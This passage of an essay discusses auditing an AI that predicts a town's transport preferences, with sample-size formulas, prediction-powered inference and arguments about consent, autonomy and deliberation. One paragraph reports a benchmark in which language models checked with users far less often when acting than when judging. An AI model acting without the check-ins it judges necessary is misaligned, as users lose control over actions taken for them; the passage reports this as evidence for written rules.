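In an audit, the system should record its predictions before the town interviews anyone, and someone else should choose the people and the questions. Otherwise the system could be tested only on what it already does well. The most useful question is whether residents prefer the timetable the system is about to choose or the one it ranks second.

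The size of the sample depends on the smallest error the town wants to catch. For an error of size d, the number of interviews is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the share of residents who choose an option. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real error of that size. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.1, n is 196, so about 200 random residents are enough to catch a ten-point error. A five-point error takes four times as many. If the town wants to know whether opinion has moved since the first survey, instead of whether a prediction is right, it needs about 244, because the first survey had sampling error too.

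In the first section's example, support for the late bus falls from 69% to 45% over the decade. If it falls steadily, the late bus loses its majority between years eight and nine. If the system keeps predicting 69% and the town interviews 200 people in years three, five, seven and nine, the year-three audit has a 38% chance of exposing the error and the year-five audit has an 89% chance. Together, these two audits have a 93% chance of exposing it more than three years before the majority is lost. All four audits take 800 interviews, while repeating the full survey every year would take 9,000.

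This saving applies to the town as a whole. If night workers are 2% of 10,000 residents, a random sample of 200 will include about four of them. The town would have to interview 99 of its 200 night workers to detect a ten-point error in that group, and 40 to detect a twenty-point error. So it should interview more people from small groups than a random sample would include, then weight each group by its share of the population when it calculates the total.

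Later surveys should oversample the groups the system is most likely to misjudge. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, points to people whose preferences are unusual for their age or gender and people who are rare in the training data, such as migrants. Peng and colleagues found that simulated people vary less than real ones, so the predictions are most likely to miss residents with unusual wishes. Later surveys should also oversample newcomers and ask more often about anything the first survey didn't cover, such as the driverless vans.

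The town doesn't have to discard the predictions when it has real answers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two in a way that stays valid however bad the predictor is. In its simplest form,

estimate = average prediction for everybody + average of (real answer − prediction) among the people interviewed

Suppose the system predicts that 60% of all residents want the late bus. Among the 200 people interviewed, it predicts 61%, but only 52% say they want it. The prediction for this group is nine points too high, so the corrected estimate for all residents is 51%.

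If the predictions are poor, this correction can give a less precise estimate than ignoring them. *PPI++* (2023) fixes the problem by multiplying every prediction by a weight λ, which falls towards zero as the predictions get worse. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, even when the predictor is biased. The next table shows how much 200 interviews are worth with each method. It assumes that opinion is evenly divided, that the system's errors fall equally on both sides, and that the system has predictions for a very large number of people.

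| Residents predicted correctly | Simple correction | Best λ | With the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 125 interviews | 0.2 | 208 interviews |
| 75% | 200 | 0.5 | 267 |
| 85% | 333 | 0.7 | 392 |
| 95% | 1,000 | 0.9 | 1,053 |

Park and colleagues' best simulations of individuals were correct about 73% of the time. At that level, 200 interviews would be as informative as about 250, so the method makes an audit somewhat cheaper but doesn't come close to replacing it. The method also requires the people interviewed to be a random sample. If only contented residents answer the phone, the correction will be wrong whatever the value of λ.

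When a question fails an audit, the town can put it to a fresh sample before deciding whether to run a new survey. If each of the four audits has ten questions, the town should expect about two false alarms over the decade, but chance alone would make a question fail twice in a row only once in 400 times. If the second sample confirms the error, the town should run a full survey on that subject and closely related ones.

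The town should ask people again, without waiting for an audit, after events such as the arrival of a new kind of transport, the hospital's move, a large housing development, a council veto, or a ticket count far from the system's forecast. It should also ask before any decision it can't undo, and whenever the predicted majority is smaller than the errors found in past audits.

The council should write these rules down instead of leaving them to the system's judgement. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) had ten language models judge whether an assistant should go ahead with a proposed action or check with its user, and then carry out some of the same tasks themselves. Every model chose to ask less often when acting than when judging, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. But the three models that were given explicit written rules followed them almost perfectly.

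Agreement between several AI systems can't replace an audit, because the systems tend to share errors. It also can't reveal drift if every system learned about the town from the same old survey.

### What an accurate prediction can't supply

If every audit came out perfectly, asking would have zero value in the sense used in the earlier table. Medical ethicists have argued for years about whether any reason to ask would remain, because doctors often have to treat people who can't say what they want.

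When patients lose the capacity to decide, relatives usually decide for them, and they misjudge the patient's wishes in around a third of cases. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, ethicists proposed training a language model on a patient's own writing and records, so that doctors could consult it in these cases. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend the idea in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* and report that another group's early prototype was up to 70.6% accurate, about as good as relatives. They concede that nobody can fully validate such a tool, since the patient can't confirm the answer, and a patient who recovers may have changed in the meantime. They reply that relatives' guesses have the same problem, so the fair test is which method better predicts the wishes of people who can still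 be asked.

Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, accept that prediction may help when a patient has left no instructions. But they argue that even a highly accurate prediction should rank below an advance directive, a document in which people state beforehand how they want to be treated. One reason is that a directive is better evidence. The other, which would apply even if predictions were perfect, is that directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary", a phrase they quote from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. Signing a directive is an act of deciding, like making a promise, and correctly predicting that someone would make a promise doesn't mean they have made it.

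Whether this matters depends on what respecting a person's autonomy requires. The survey of German doctors distinguishes autonomy as authenticity (decisions fit the person's preferences) from autonomy as sovereignty (the person makes the decisions). An accurate prediction can help a decision fit the person's preferences, but the person still isn't the one making it, which is also true when a relative guesses what they would want.

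The town's case for prediction is weaker than the hospital's, because its residents can answer. This hardly matters for most of the timetable, since few people want a say in whether a bus leaves at 8.05 or 8.07, and residents can agree once, in advance, to let the system decide such things. Consent matters more when a decision takes away something a resident relies on, or goes beyond what residents agreed to let the system decide. Pochampally treats permission as a separate reason to ask, which can apply even when the system knows every fact. A system may be certain that a user would agree to delete a file permanently and still need to ask, because the file belongs to the user.

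Earp and colleagues discuss having the predictor draft an advance directive while the person can still edit and approve it, which would make consent easier to get. The town could likewise send residents the answers it predicts for them and invite corrections. This takes less effort than a survey, but people tend to accept what is already filled in, so their replies would be weaker evidence than answers to a blank form. The replies would be more useful for getting consent than for checking accuracy, and the town shouldn't use them as an audit.

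Accountability also requires someone to have made the decision. If residents vote for a timetable and it goes badly, they share responsibility, and if the council chooses it, they can vote the council out. If the council says it only followed a prediction of what residents wanted, it is claiming their authority for a choice they never made. A resident who objects may then be told that the system can predict what people like them want better than they can, which is hard to dispute. Publishing the audits would at least let residents see how often the system's predictions about them had been right.

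Deliberation is the hardest of these to replace, because people sometimes have no settled view until they have talked a question through. Suppose an AI can correctly predict a meeting's verdict, as Steiner expected, and it predicts that residents would give up the late bus in return for a shared taxi after an evening's discussion. That prediction describes residents who have attended the meeting. If the town acted on it without holding one, the residents wouldn't have heard from the patients who need the midday service or agreed to any exchange. They would still hold their earlier opinions and would know only that their bus had gone.
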